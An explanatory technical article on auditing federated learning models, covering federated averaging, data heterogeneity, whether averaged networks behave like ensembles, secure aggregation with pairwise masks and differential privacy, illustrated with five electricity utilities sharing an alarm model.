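# Auditing Federated Learning Models and Validating Them in Operation

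## How a federated model is made and what an audit of it must answer

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several holders keep on their own systems. Each holder, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only an update, a set of numbers taken from the trained copy. A server, the aggregator, combines the updates into a single global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Their clients were mobile phones, holding data such as typed messages and photographs. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method for records they cannot pool.

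Federated learning protects data by ensuring that nobody holds all the records. This also makes the finished model hard to check, because nobody can search all the records for the cause of a mistake. An audit is an independent check of a stated claim about a model, and in a federation it is often unclear who could carry one out.

Suppose five neighbouring electricity utilities share an alarm model. When something goes wrong on a grid, substations send dozens of alarms at once, and the model labels the event, for example as a line fault or a broken sensor. The control-room operator then has seconds to decide whether to cut off the line, and is accountable for the decision. The utilities will not pool their records because the records show where each grid is weak. A jointly owned service company runs the aggregator. The largest utility, Inland, has 9,000 labelled events to train on, and the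 smallest, Coast, has 1,000. *RESILAGENT* (Kekatos, Koutidis and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design for European grids but does not yet measure how the federated part performs.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The aggregator chooses which clients will take part and sends them the current global model with a training program.
2. Each client runs the program on its own data. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, in small steps that reduce the error on local examples.
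3. Each client returns its new weights, or the changes from the old ones. The data stay where they are.
4. The aggregator averages the returned weights. The result is the global model that opens the next round.

McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging. The average in the last step is a weighted one:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the set of weights that client $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of training examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. Each client's weights count in proportion to the number of examples it holds.

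In a round with only Inland and Coast, a single weight might start at 0.50. Training on Inland's 9,000 events lowers it to 0.40, while training on Coast's 1,000 events raises it to 0.90. The new global value is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.45, so the weight falls even though Coast's data raised it sharply. An auditor also can't tell from 0.45 alone what each client returned, because the result would be the same if both had returned 0.45.

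Inland's size gives it a second advantage. In federated averaging, each client makes a set number of passes over its data per round, in small batches. With five passes and batches of 50, Inland makes 900 updates to its copy of the model before the averaging, while Coast makes 100. Inland's copy therefore has more chance to move away from the common starting point, and it also gets more weight in the average.

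Averaging the weights of neural networks can fail badly. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two was a bad model when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network. In federated averaging, all clients therefore start each round from the same model.

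The same paper argues that the aggregator has no reason to keep an update once it has applied it. Discarding updates is sensible for privacy, but unless someone logs them, an auditor loses the evidence of who moved the model, and in which direction, in each round. Many aggregators never have access to individual updates, because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum.

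### Kinds of federation

Federations come in two sizes, which give an auditor very different material to work with. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) separates "cross-silo" federations, typically of 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" federations of phones and sensors, which can have up to ten billion clients. In a cross-silo federation, such as that of the five utilities, each client has a name, is nearly always online and can take part in every round.

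A phone, by contrast, will probably contribute only once to a given model. The aggregator has no identifier for finding it afterwards, and 5% or more of the devices in a round can be expected to drop out. Avent and colleagues estimate that training one model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google has launched more than thirty language models for its Gboard phone keyboard this way. Asking which phone is responsible for a keyboard suggestion is close to meaningless, but the utilities will reasonably want to know which of them is responsible for a false alarm.

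Cross-silo federations also rely on a different kind of trust. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of such federations. All described projects between organisations that had established relationships and legal contracts, and every deployment had a single trusted party to coordinate it. A contract gives the clients recourse if someone cheats, but does not help them detect the cheating.

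Federations are also divided by what their clients' data have in common. In a horizontal federation, the clients record the same features about different cases. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two regional banks, which keep the same kinds of record about different customers. In a vertical federation, the clients hold different features of the same cases. The paper's example is a bank and an online shop in the same city, where the bank records what residents earn and spend and the shop records what they browse and buy. The utilities' federation is horizontal, since all five record the same measurements on different grids. If a utility and a weather service trained a model together on the same substations, that federation would be vertical.

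Vertical federations do not fit the formula above, because their clients exchange intermediate results instead of whole sets of weights. Each party ends up with only the part of the model that belongs to its own features, so the parties must cooperate to produce every output, which is an undesirable dependency in a control room. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, call this a "double black box", because neither the parties' partial outputs nor the way the coordinator combines them is visible. They knew of no research on how a human could oversee such a system.

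### Heterogeneity and alpha

Most questions about averaging arise because the clients' data are not like random samples from one common pool. Avent and colleagues distinguish several forms of this heterogeneity. Clients may hold different amounts of data. They may see the same kinds of event in different proportions, as when Coast has many faults from salt on its insulators and Inland has almost none. The same kind of event may look different in one client's measurements because its equipment is older. The most serious problem for a shared model is that the same measurements may mean different things, so that a flicker which is a salt fault at Coast is a failing sensor at Inland. A single model without information about which utility it is serving cannot be right about that flicker in both places, however much data the five utilities collect. Avent and colleagues suggest that such cases may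 need a model adapted to each client.

Researchers usually create heterogeneity artificially, by dividing a public dataset among imaginary clients, and they set its strength with a parameter called alpha. The method follows Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each client they drew a set of class proportions $q$ at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one:

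$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

where $p$ is the mix of classes in the population as a whole. With a very large alpha every client gets the population's mix. As alpha approaches zero, each client ends up with examples of a single class.

Hsu and colleagues divided 50,000 small photographs in ten classes among 100 clients, 500 to each, and ran federated averaging at eight values of alpha. Accuracy was worst at the lowest values, which produce the most uneven splits. With five clients per round, it fell to around 35% there, against 86.0% for a model trained on the pooled data. They then changed only the server's update, carrying over part of the direction of earlier rounds into each new one, a technique called momentum. Accuracy in the same setting stayed above 75%. Much of the accuracy loss on uneven splits was therefore due to how the server combined the updates.

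Alpha values need careful reading for other reasons too. The formula above multiplies alpha by $p$, so with ten equally common classes an alpha of 1 gives each class a parameter of 0.1. If a paper instead gives every class the full alpha, the same value describes a much milder split. Small differences in alpha can matter. In *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), heat-map explanations held up at an alpha of 0.3 or more but became untrustworthy near 0.1. Alpha, as Hsu and colleagues used it, also varies only the mix of classes, and their clients all held the same amount of data. Several of the practitioners whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed saw unequal amounts of data as the main difference between clients, and resented partners who contributed little and gained much. Good results at a low alpha in the laboratory also do not show that a model can handle Coast's flicker.

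### Four questions for an audit

People who ask whether they can trust a federated model may want to know any of four things.

The operator at Coast wants to know whether the model works on Coast's grid, which a figure for the whole federation cannot show. If the model labels 95% of Inland's events correctly but only 60% of Coast's, it still scores 91.5% on the two sets together. For this reason, GovTech's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, a deployment guide from Singapore's government technology agency, calls for results at each participant. Someone must still judge the quality of each client's test data, and the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can compare one client's data with another's or check the quality of the whole. The natural benchmark, a model trained on all the data together, is also missing. Yang and colleagues partly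 define federated learning as training that comes very close to this model's accuracy. Kuo and colleagues found that clients often ask for this comparison, even where the law prevents anyone from training the pooled model.

The operator also asks why the model gave this output. An explanation might point to a voltage reading or to the order in which the alarms arrived. It must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove the output and does not merely sound plausible to an engineer. The output may still be wrong, in which case a faithful explanation lets the operator see the mistake.

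The clients and the aggregator are the main parties who need to know who contributed to the output. After a false alarm has cut off a town, four utilities will want to know whether the fifth's data caused it, and the aggregator will want to know whose updates to examine or exclude. Credit matters as much as blame, since clients may be competitors and may suspect each other of taking the model while contributing little. A log can show who took part in each round, but client attribution is needed to estimate whose data moved the model towards this particular label.

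Finally, the regulator asks whether the training happened as stated, with the agreed program, on the data the clients said they used, and with every valid update counted. The clients and the aggregator have the same question about each other, but neither can see much of what the other does. Daly and colleagues at Google concede that current systems offer little means of verifying what the server computes, and that checking the clients' work can be difficult too. Ge and Koshizuka (2026), in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning*, point out that the aggregator cannot tell whether a client's data were stale or incomplete when it produced an update. This could happen without an attack, for example if a utility renamed a column in its database. Federation does let each holder keep control of its own data and see more clearly who uses them and for what,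 which the European Union counts as better accountability.

The answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. The utilities could prove that every training step was done correctly and still have a model that fails at Coast, because the agreed procedure gave Coast, the smallest of the five, the least weight. A model could also work well everywhere even though one client trained it on records that client had no right to use.

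### Three time scales

The control room can use an answer only if it comes in time. Real-time validation means checking a model, a new version of it or one of its outputs before someone must act. The time available depends on what is being checked.

A single output has to be checked within seconds. The check must run alongside the alarm, on the utility's own computers, using only what is already there. It can test whether the measurements resemble anything in the training data, or whether a simpler rule agrees with the label, but there is no time to make inquiries at five companies. The operator can know at that moment that the training was sound only if somebody established it earlier and attached the result to the model.

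The utilities can spend hours or days checking a new version, because they decide when it goes live. In the process Avent and colleagues describe, the models that circulate during training never serve users. Engineers first test candidates on clients that took no part in the training, then release the chosen one to some users while others keep the old version, and withdraw it if it behaves badly. The five utilities could run the new model in one control room for a week, without using its output, while the old one stays in service. GovTech adds the records needed to withdraw a version, including a register of the clients, code and settings used for each version and the earlier version to restore.

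Slow change between versions takes weeks or seasons, and it is the easiest to miss because no event prompts anyone to look. When Coast connects a large solar farm, the normal pattern of voltages shifts, and the model becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed it. The aggregator can't see this until Coast next sends an update, and perhaps not even then. Ge and Koshizuka therefore argue that clients should report continuously on the state of their data and systems, with signed summaries tied to each training round, instead of passing one inspection when they join. Their prototype has two participants, and its trust scores do not yet affect which updates the aggregator accepts.

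## Whether an averaged model is an ensemble

Federated averaging, the usual way to train a federated model, produces a single network, although people often describe the result as a complex ensemble, a collection of the clients' models acting together. Under certain conditions, the network does behave much like an ensemble. An actual ensemble would be easier to audit. After a false alarm, an auditor could run Coast's model and Inland's model separately on the same measurements, see which one produced the wrong label, and leave one out to see whether the label changes. Some federated systems do allow this.

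### Averaging outputs and averaging weights

Let $f(x; w)$ be the output of a model with weights $w$ for an input $x$, and suppose that $K$ clients have each trained a model. A prediction ensemble keeps all $K$ models, runs each of them on the input and averages the outputs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} f(x; w_k)$$

Federated averaging takes the mean of the weights and runs the one model that results:

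$$f\left(x;\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} w_k\right)$$

If clients count in proportion to their data, $n_k/n$ replaces $1/K$ in both expressions and the comparison stays the same.

For a linear model, the averaged model and the ensemble give the same output. Suppose the alarm score is a single weight times the drop in voltage, and the weight is 2 at Inland and 4 at Coast. For a drop of 3, the two models give scores of 6 and 12, with a mean of 9. The averaged weight is 3, which also gives a score of 9. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proves the same for any network whose output changes linearly with its weights along the straight line between the two models.

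A nonlinear last step is enough to make the averaged model's output differ from the average of the individual models' outputs. Many classifiers turn a score into a probability with an S-shaped logistic curve. If two models give scores of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, while the averaged score of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. The label is the same either way, but an operator told to act above 0.80 would act only on the 0.88.

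Neural networks are nonlinear throughout. Their most common unit, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. For example, the one-neuron models ReLU($x$) and ReLU($-x$) have weights 1 and −1. At $x = 2$ they output 2 and 0, so an ensemble that averages their outputs gives 1. Averaging their weights instead produces a neuron with weight 0, which outputs 0 for every input.

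### When the two nearly agree

The gap is small when the models' weights lie close together. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, show why. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the weights and $\Delta_k = w_k - \bar w$ the distance of model $k$ from it. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the output as a straight line near $\bar w$ and collects the error in a last term:

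$$f(x; w_k) = f(x; \bar w) + \nabla f(x; \bar w)\cdot \Delta_k + O(\lVert\Delta_k\rVert^2)$$

Averaging this over all the models gives the ensemble's output. The models' differences from their mean add up to zero, so the middle term disappears, and the ensemble differs from the averaged network only by second-order terms. Halving every model's distance from the mean reduces this gap to about a quarter. The individual models differ from one another by first-order amounts, which shrink more slowly, so when the models are close together, the averaged network approximates the ensemble better than any member does.

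Izmailov and colleagues compared an averaged network with an ensemble on a 100-class image classification task, using copies of the network saved at intervals during one training run. Consecutive copies gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images. The averaged network and the ensemble were closer, agreeing on 95.26%, but they still disagreed on nearly one image in twenty, even though the copies had all trained on the same data. Copies from five utilities with different faults and equipment will usually differ more from one another.

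### Swapped neurons and the loss barrier

Networks that have trained separately from different starting points can be far apart even when they do exactly the same thing. Consider a network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The hidden neurons have weights (1, −1) and the output layer gives them weights (1, −1), so the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

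A second network has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1). It also computes $x$, so an ensemble of the two is right at every input. Averaging their weights gives (0, 0) in both layers, so the averaged network always outputs 0.

The cause is permutation symmetry. The order of the neurons within a hidden layer is arbitrary, and one can shuffle them freely as long as the next layer's connections move with them. In matrix form, with $\Pi$ a shuffling of the neurons, $U$ and $b$ the hidden layer's weights and offsets, $V$ the output weights and $\sigma$ the ReLU,

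$$V\sigma(Ux + b) = (V\Pi^{\top})\,\sigma(\Pi U x + \Pi b).$$

A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, so a network with three such layers has nearly $10^{3498}$ versions that behave identically. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) cite this figure in *Training-time Neuron Alignment through Permutation Subspace for Improving Linear Mode Connectivity* to explain why finding the right order after training is hard. Averaging combines neurons that occupy the same position, whether or not they do the same job.

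Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. They move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, compute the loss $L$ (the error that training tries to reduce) at each point, and record how far it rises above the level expected from the two ends:

$$B(w_a, w_b) = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1}\Big[L(\lambda w_a + (1-\lambda) w_b) - \big(\lambda L(w_a) + (1-\lambda) L(w_b)\big)\Big]$$

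In the swapped pair, the network at position $\lambda$ computes $(2\lambda - 1)^2 x$. The error is zero at both ends. At the midpoint, the output for $x = 2$ is 0, so the barrier at that input is 4 under squared error. If the first network came from Inland and made up 90% of the average, the output would be 1.28 instead of 2, so giving the larger client more weight reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

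Two networks are "linearly mode connected" when the barrier between them is near zero. Linear mode connectivity is a weaker property than equivalence to an ensemble, because two models can have the same loss and make different mistakes. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) adds that a low barrier means little when both models are poor, since their average may be equally poor.

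One remedy is to reorder one network's neurons before averaging, so that similar ones line up. Researchers have conjectured that, with the right reordering, nearly all the solutions found by ordinary training would average well. In *Wasserstein Barycenter-based Model Fusion and Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Akash, Li and García Trillos (2022) found partial support for this in several kinds of network, including recurrent ones. After they matched the neurons, the loss rose only slightly along the straight line between the two networks' weights.

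Even after alignment, averaging weights and averaging outputs have different effects. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 image classifiers at each of several widths and aligned them in pairs. In the widest networks, moving a network's weights a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner's raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while moving them the same distance towards an unaligned partner's lowered it by 0.07 points. Combining weight mixing with output mixing then beat the ordinary ensemble, which could not have happened if the two operations were interchangeable.

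Very wide networks are the best case for the ensemble description. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged independently trained networks without any reordering. At 32 times the usual width, the average of two image classifiers was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, and its final scores were almost proportional to those of an ensemble. They explain this with a rule for the output of layer $\ell$:

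$$f_\ell(x; \lambda w_a + (1-\lambda) w_b) = \lambda^{\ell} f_\ell(x; w_a) + (1-\lambda)^{\ell} f_\ell(x; w_b)$$

Because of these powers, the averaged network's scores are one sixteenth of the ensemble's when there are five layers and equal weights. The labels agree, but the stated confidence is far too low until someone rescales it. If Inland has a weight of 0.9 and Coast 0.1, Coast's share of the final score would be about 0.002% ($0.1^5$ against $0.9^5$). Ito and colleagues checked the rule layer by layer only for equal weights, on fairly simple datasets, and it failed when they weakened a common training penalty on large network weights. Even so, a client's influence on the final score may not be proportional to its share of the data.

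### Why a common start helps

Federated averaging mostly avoids the problem of swapped neurons because every client starts each round from the same global model. The seventh neuron in Coast's copy begins with the same weights as the seventh in Inland's, and a short period of training rarely changes its function. *Model Merging* (2026) describes a small experiment with ten clients that supports this. When the clients shared a starting point, an algorithm for matching neurons left every neuron in place, so the result was the same as plain averaging. When they started from different random weights, matching did clearly better than plain averaging.

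A little shared training helps further. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when networks trained together at first and then separately, a longer shared phase lowered the loss on the straight line between the finished networks. A shared phase much shorter than the full training was enough to remove the barrier. A federation's clients are in a similar position after the first few rounds.

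Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, asked whether averaging then works because the averaged network behaves like an ensemble. They showed that its outputs nearly match an ensemble's if the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each weight, stops changing before the networks separate. In their experiment the barrier did vanish at about the time the gradients steadied. But some gradients kept changing, so they concluded that this could not be the full explanation. Evidently an averaged network can work well even when the argument for treating it as an ensemble does not hold.

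Starting clients from the same weights doesn't guarantee a good average either, if they train for too long between averages. Li and colleagues point out that two networks with the same initial weights and the same data can still end up with a loss barrier between them when they see the examples in a different order. Their remedy for federated training is to freeze a random selection of weights during each round, the same ones at every client, which makes it harder for neurons to swap positions. *Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) attributes failed averages to models moving further apart than the width of the bowl-shaped region around a good solution.

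The copies diverge faster when they are trained on different data. In *Leveraging Function Space Aggregation for Federated Learning at Scale*, Dhawan, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) gave two clients a curve to learn, each from its own range of inputs. When the ranges did not overlap, the averaged network fitted neither client's data after one round. Their alternative method weights each client's parameters by how strongly they affect that client's predictions, and the combined network fitted both clients' data. Under that method, Coast might supply most of one parameter and almost none of another, so its share can't be expressed as a single percentage.

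The same paper proposes a check that a federation can run without moving any data. Each client $i$ compares the loss $L_i$ of the global model $w_G$ on its own data with the loss of the copy $w_i$ it has just trained, and the aggregator averages the differences:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(L_i(w_G) - L_i(w_i)\big)$$

This "client-server barrier" measures how much averaging hurt the clients in that round. The mean can hide a large loss at Coast, so an auditor should ask for the five differences separately. Each utility should compute its difference on events it kept out of training, because a freshly trained copy scores misleadingly well on the examples it has just learned. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns of a related outcome, in which the averaged model's behaviour matches no client's local conditions.

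Adilova and colleagues looked for the layer where averaging fails in an 18-layer image network. Their tests included two clients who trained separately, on similar data and on very dissimilar data. Averaging the whole networks produced a barrier in every case, but averaging any one layer and leaving the rest unchanged produced none. (The two-neuron example above is too small to show this, since averaging either of its layers alone already ruins it.) When they averaged more and more layers together, the barrier came from the middle of the network. Checking each layer separately can therefore miss a failure of the whole network. These tests averaged the models once, at the end of separate training, and Adilova and colleagues left the effect of repeated averaging for later work.

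### Why many rounds leave no members

The final global model is the average of the copies that the clients returned in the last round, and if those copies were close together, it behaves much like an ensemble of them. But Coast's last copy is the previous global model, which every client had already influenced, trained briefly at Coast, so it is not a model of Coast's data alone.

A single weight can show the mixing. Suppose Inland's data favour a value of 0 and Coast's a value of 1, local training moves the weight halfway to the favoured value, and the two clients count equally. Starting from 0, Inland returns 0 and Coast returns 0.5, so the average is 0.25. In the second round, both start from that average. Inland returns 0.125 and Coast returns 0.625, so the new average is 0.375. Coast training alone would have reached 0.75 after two rounds, but Inland had pulled down the average it started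 from. Inland's 0.125 is entirely due to Coast, since Inland alone would have stayed at 0. Leaving out Coast's last copy would remove one round of its influence and keep the rest. After hundreds of rounds, nearly all of its influence would remain, and in a federation of phones a given client probably took no part in the last round.

The limiting case makes the point more sharply. McMahan and colleagues used as their baseline a version in which each client takes a single training step per round, on all its data at once. If $g_k$ is client $k$'s gradient (here, the direction in weight space in which its loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ the step size, the average of the returned weights is

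$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k.$$

When all clients take part, the right-hand side is exactly the step that a central computer would take if it held all the data. Apart from rounding, the federation therefore produces the same network as central training by this method, which is not an ensemble. Longer local training makes the federated network diverge from the centrally trained one, but it does not create ensemble members.

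What an auditor can separate is the rounds. Jeffares and colleagues write a trained network's output as its initial output plus the change made at each step, and the same identity holds for the global model after each round $t$:

$$f(x; w_T) = f(x; w_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(x; w_t) - f(x; w_{t-1})\big]$$

If the aggregator kept every version, the utilities could find the round in which the false alarm first appeared. But each round's change is the difference between two versions of the whole network, and it cannot label an alarm by itself. Dividing that change among the clients requires further approximations, and methods that divide it layer by layer also need each client's update.

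### Federated systems that are ensembles

A federation can also keep its clients' models separate and combine their outputs. In one-shot federated learning, each client trains a model to completion and sends it once. *Towards One-shot Federated Learning* (2025) describes the standard way to combine these models, a weighted sum of their scores in which clients are weighted equally or by the amount of data they hold. The five utilities would then run five networks for every alarm, which takes five times the computation. This is feasible in a control room but not in a federation of a million phones.

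In return, an ensemble lets operators see when its models disagree. Suppose Inland's model puts the probability of a salt fault at Coast at 0.30 and Coast's model puts it at 0.95. With weights of 9 to 1, the combined probability is 0.365, and the ensemble misses the fault. But the operator at Coast can see that the model trained on local data gave a much higher probability, which an averaged network cannot show.

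Tree ensembles also keep their parts. A decision tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and an ensemble adds up the results of many trees. If each utility grows its own trees, every tree has a known origin. But if the utilities build each tree jointly from combined statistics, an auditor can still follow its questions but cannot attribute it to one utility. Boosting, a popular method, fits each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left, so a late tree makes little sense alone. Some federations merge their trees or rules into one model small enough to read.

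Distillation trains a single new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the clients' models, which act as an ensemble of teachers, on a shared set of inputs. Only the student goes into service. If the shared inputs include no salt faults, the student may never learn what Coast's model had learned about them, however well it matches its teachers on other inputs.

An additive model gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results. When the aggregator averages the clients' curves point by point, the averaged model's score is exactly the mean of the clients' scores, the same score an ensemble would give by averaging them. *Physically Constrained Federated Additive Models for O-RAN SLA-Risk Prediction* (2026) adds that all clients must fix their curves to a common zero point, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a real disagreement between curves from a difference in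 their vertical level.

| Form | What runs for each alarm | What an auditor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged network | One network | Its weights and its response to any input; earlier versions and clients' updates only if someone kept them |
| Averaged additive model | One curve per measurement | The shared curves; each client's curves if the aggregator receives them separately |
| Prediction ensemble | Every member model | Each member's output, the spread between them, and the result with one member left out |
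| Tree ensemble | Every tree | The questions in each tree; its origin if clients grew their trees separately |
| Distilled network | One network | The student; its teachers and the shared inputs only if someone kept them |

### One network with many sources

In the common case, the global model is a single network rather than a "complex ensemble". The smaller digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues used has 199,210 weights, and the average of any number of such networks also has 199,210. The global model is therefore the same size and runs at the same speed as a centrally trained one of the same design, and engineers can apply the same explanation tools to it. Where the differences between clients were moderate, *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* found heat-map explanations at least as faithful as after central training.

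Like any large neural network, an averaged network is hard to understand. Federation also makes evidence outside the network harder to obtain. After a false alarm, engineers with a central dataset can search it for similar events, correct the labels and train again without the suspect records. The five utilities would have to ask one another to search, and to repeat the training they would need every client back with the data it held at the time. The updates that could show when the error entered may be missing. Even a complete set would not show whether each client's data were sound, a gap that Ge and Koshizuka identified. A smaller network would be easier to understand, but it would not restore this evidence.

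## What privacy protection hides from an auditor

After a false alarm, the clients' updates would be the best evidence of where the error came from, but federations often hide them because anyone who can read an update may learn something about the data that produced it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues warn in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) that a phone's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed. A utility's update might likewise show where its grid is weak.

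### Who sees what

In plain federated learning, the aggregator sees all updates, and only its own rules limit what it does with them. Under Google's strict rules for its phone keyboard, the training service keeps no log of individual updates and gives nobody access to them, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). Engineers can see the averaged model after each round, and many more people can access the final model.

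Three kinds of technical protection, which federations can combine, reduce the need to trust such rules. Secure aggregation shows the aggregator only the total of the updates. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one client. Encrypted updates let servers carry out agreed calculations on numbers they cannot read.

| Party | Plain federated learning | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy (aggregator adds the noise) | Encrypted updates |
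|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own data and update; each global model | The same | The same, with noisy global models | The same as in plain federated learning |
| Aggregator | Every update | The total, and who took part | Every update, before the noise | Unreadable updates; results of agreed calculations |
| Outside auditor | The finished model; any updates the aggregator kept | The finished model; any totals the aggregator kept | The noisy model; any updates the aggregator kept | The finished model; any results the servers kept |

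The operator sees the finished model's outputs in every case.

### Adding up masked updates

In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the values 5, 7 and 9, and the lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 3, clients 1 and 3 share 4, and clients 2 and 3 share 2.

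- Client 1 sends 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.
- Client 2 sends 7 − 3 + 2 = 6.
- Client 3 sends 9 − 4 − 2 = 3.

The server adds 12, 6 and 3 and gets 21, which is also the sum of 5, 7 and 9, because every mask enters once with a plus and once with a minus. In general, client $u$ with value $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share. The last term means that numbers wrap round at $R$, like hours on a clock. With masks drawn evenly from the whole range, every possible message is equally likely whatever value lies beneath it. A real update needs a mask for each of its weights, and the two clients generate these from a short shared key. With 1,024 clients and about a million numbers each, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates openly.

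A client can go offline partway through a round. If client 3 disappears before sending its message, the server has a total of 18, although the remaining clients' values add up to only 12. The extra 6 comes from the masks 4 and 2, which client 3's message would have cancelled. To allow for this, every client splits the key behind its masks into shares at the start of the round and gives one to each of the other clients. A fixed minimum number of shares restores the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The server collects enough shares from the remaining clients, works out the masks 4 and 2, and subtracts them. If too few clients remain, the round fails. *LightSecAgg* (So, He et al., 2022) notes that this kind of recovery becomes substantially more complex as more clients drop out.

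If client 3 was merely slow, recovery can expose its value. Once its message of 3 arrives, the server can undo the pairwise masks and read the value, 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask and distributes shares of that too. For any client, the server may recover either the key behind the pairwise masks or the private mask, and honest clients never release shares of both. With a private mask of 10, client 3's late message would be 13, and removing the pairwise masks would give the server 19, which is still masked.

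Secure aggregation protects less in a small federation. In a federation of five utilities, four could combine their updates and subtract them from the total to find the fifth's. A dishonest server could also isolate one utility's update by inventing the other four clients. Daly and colleagues described fake clients in 2024 as an open problem for phones, but five companies that know one another can register their keys in advance to prevent this.

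### What an auditor can do with a total

An auditor who has only the total of 21 cannot recover the 5, 7 and 9. This rules out the direct ways of finding out who contributed to an output, including attribution methods such as TraceFL, which need each client's separate model. Each utility could keep its own updates and hand them over after an incident, but the auditor would then need proof that these were the updates the utility had sent.

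The aggregator may not know how much weight a client claimed. In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) simulated hospitals training a model on recordings of brain activity. Each hospital's masked message contained its number of training examples as well as its update, so a hospital that overstated the number would gain influence unnoticed. Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to prevent clients from sabotaging the model or anyone from inferring private data from the finished model.

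Masks don't affect tests of the finished model. Coast can still run the model on its own events, each utility can compute how much the averaging hurt it, and engineers can explain an output, since that takes only the model and the input.

The utilities can even check that the server added correctly. Rajabi and Toorani use an independent notary, which publishes a seed for a fresh list of random numbers $u$ in each round, one for each number in an update. Every client multiplies its update $z_k$ by the list, term by term, adds up the products and sends the notary the single number that results. The notary adds these numbers together. The same calculation on the server's announced total must then agree:

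$$\Big\langle u, \sum_k z_k \Big\rangle = \sum_k \langle u, z_k\rangle$$

A wrong total will almost certainly fail this test. The test covers only the clients that the server lists as contributors, and a client that trained on the wrong records would still pass. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) proposes a check that works with secure aggregation and without a separate cryptographic proof. A client plants a short-lived pattern in its update and looks for it in the new global model, without the server knowing which client is checking. Proving that each client trained honestly requires more demanding tools, such as zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware.

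### Noise and the influence of one client

Secure aggregation leaves the total exact, and an exact total can still give something away. Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one client from what the federation releases. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two collections of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one client's data, and for any set $S$ of possible models,

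$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the federation would have been about as likely to produce the same model without any one client, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Daly and colleagues gave values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 for Google's keyboard models. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, which limits how much one client can change that likelihood, therefore ranges from about 2.7 to about 880,000. These are worst-case limits and the real leakage may be much smaller, but the highest value guarantees very little.

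To meet the definition, a federation caps the size of each update and adds enough noise to hide any single one. If the aggregator adds the noise, clients have to trust it to do so, and it sees their updates before the noise is added. Clients can instead each add a little noise before secure aggregation, which also protects them from an aggregator that tries to inspect their updates, but Daly and colleagues found that this still gave worse models.

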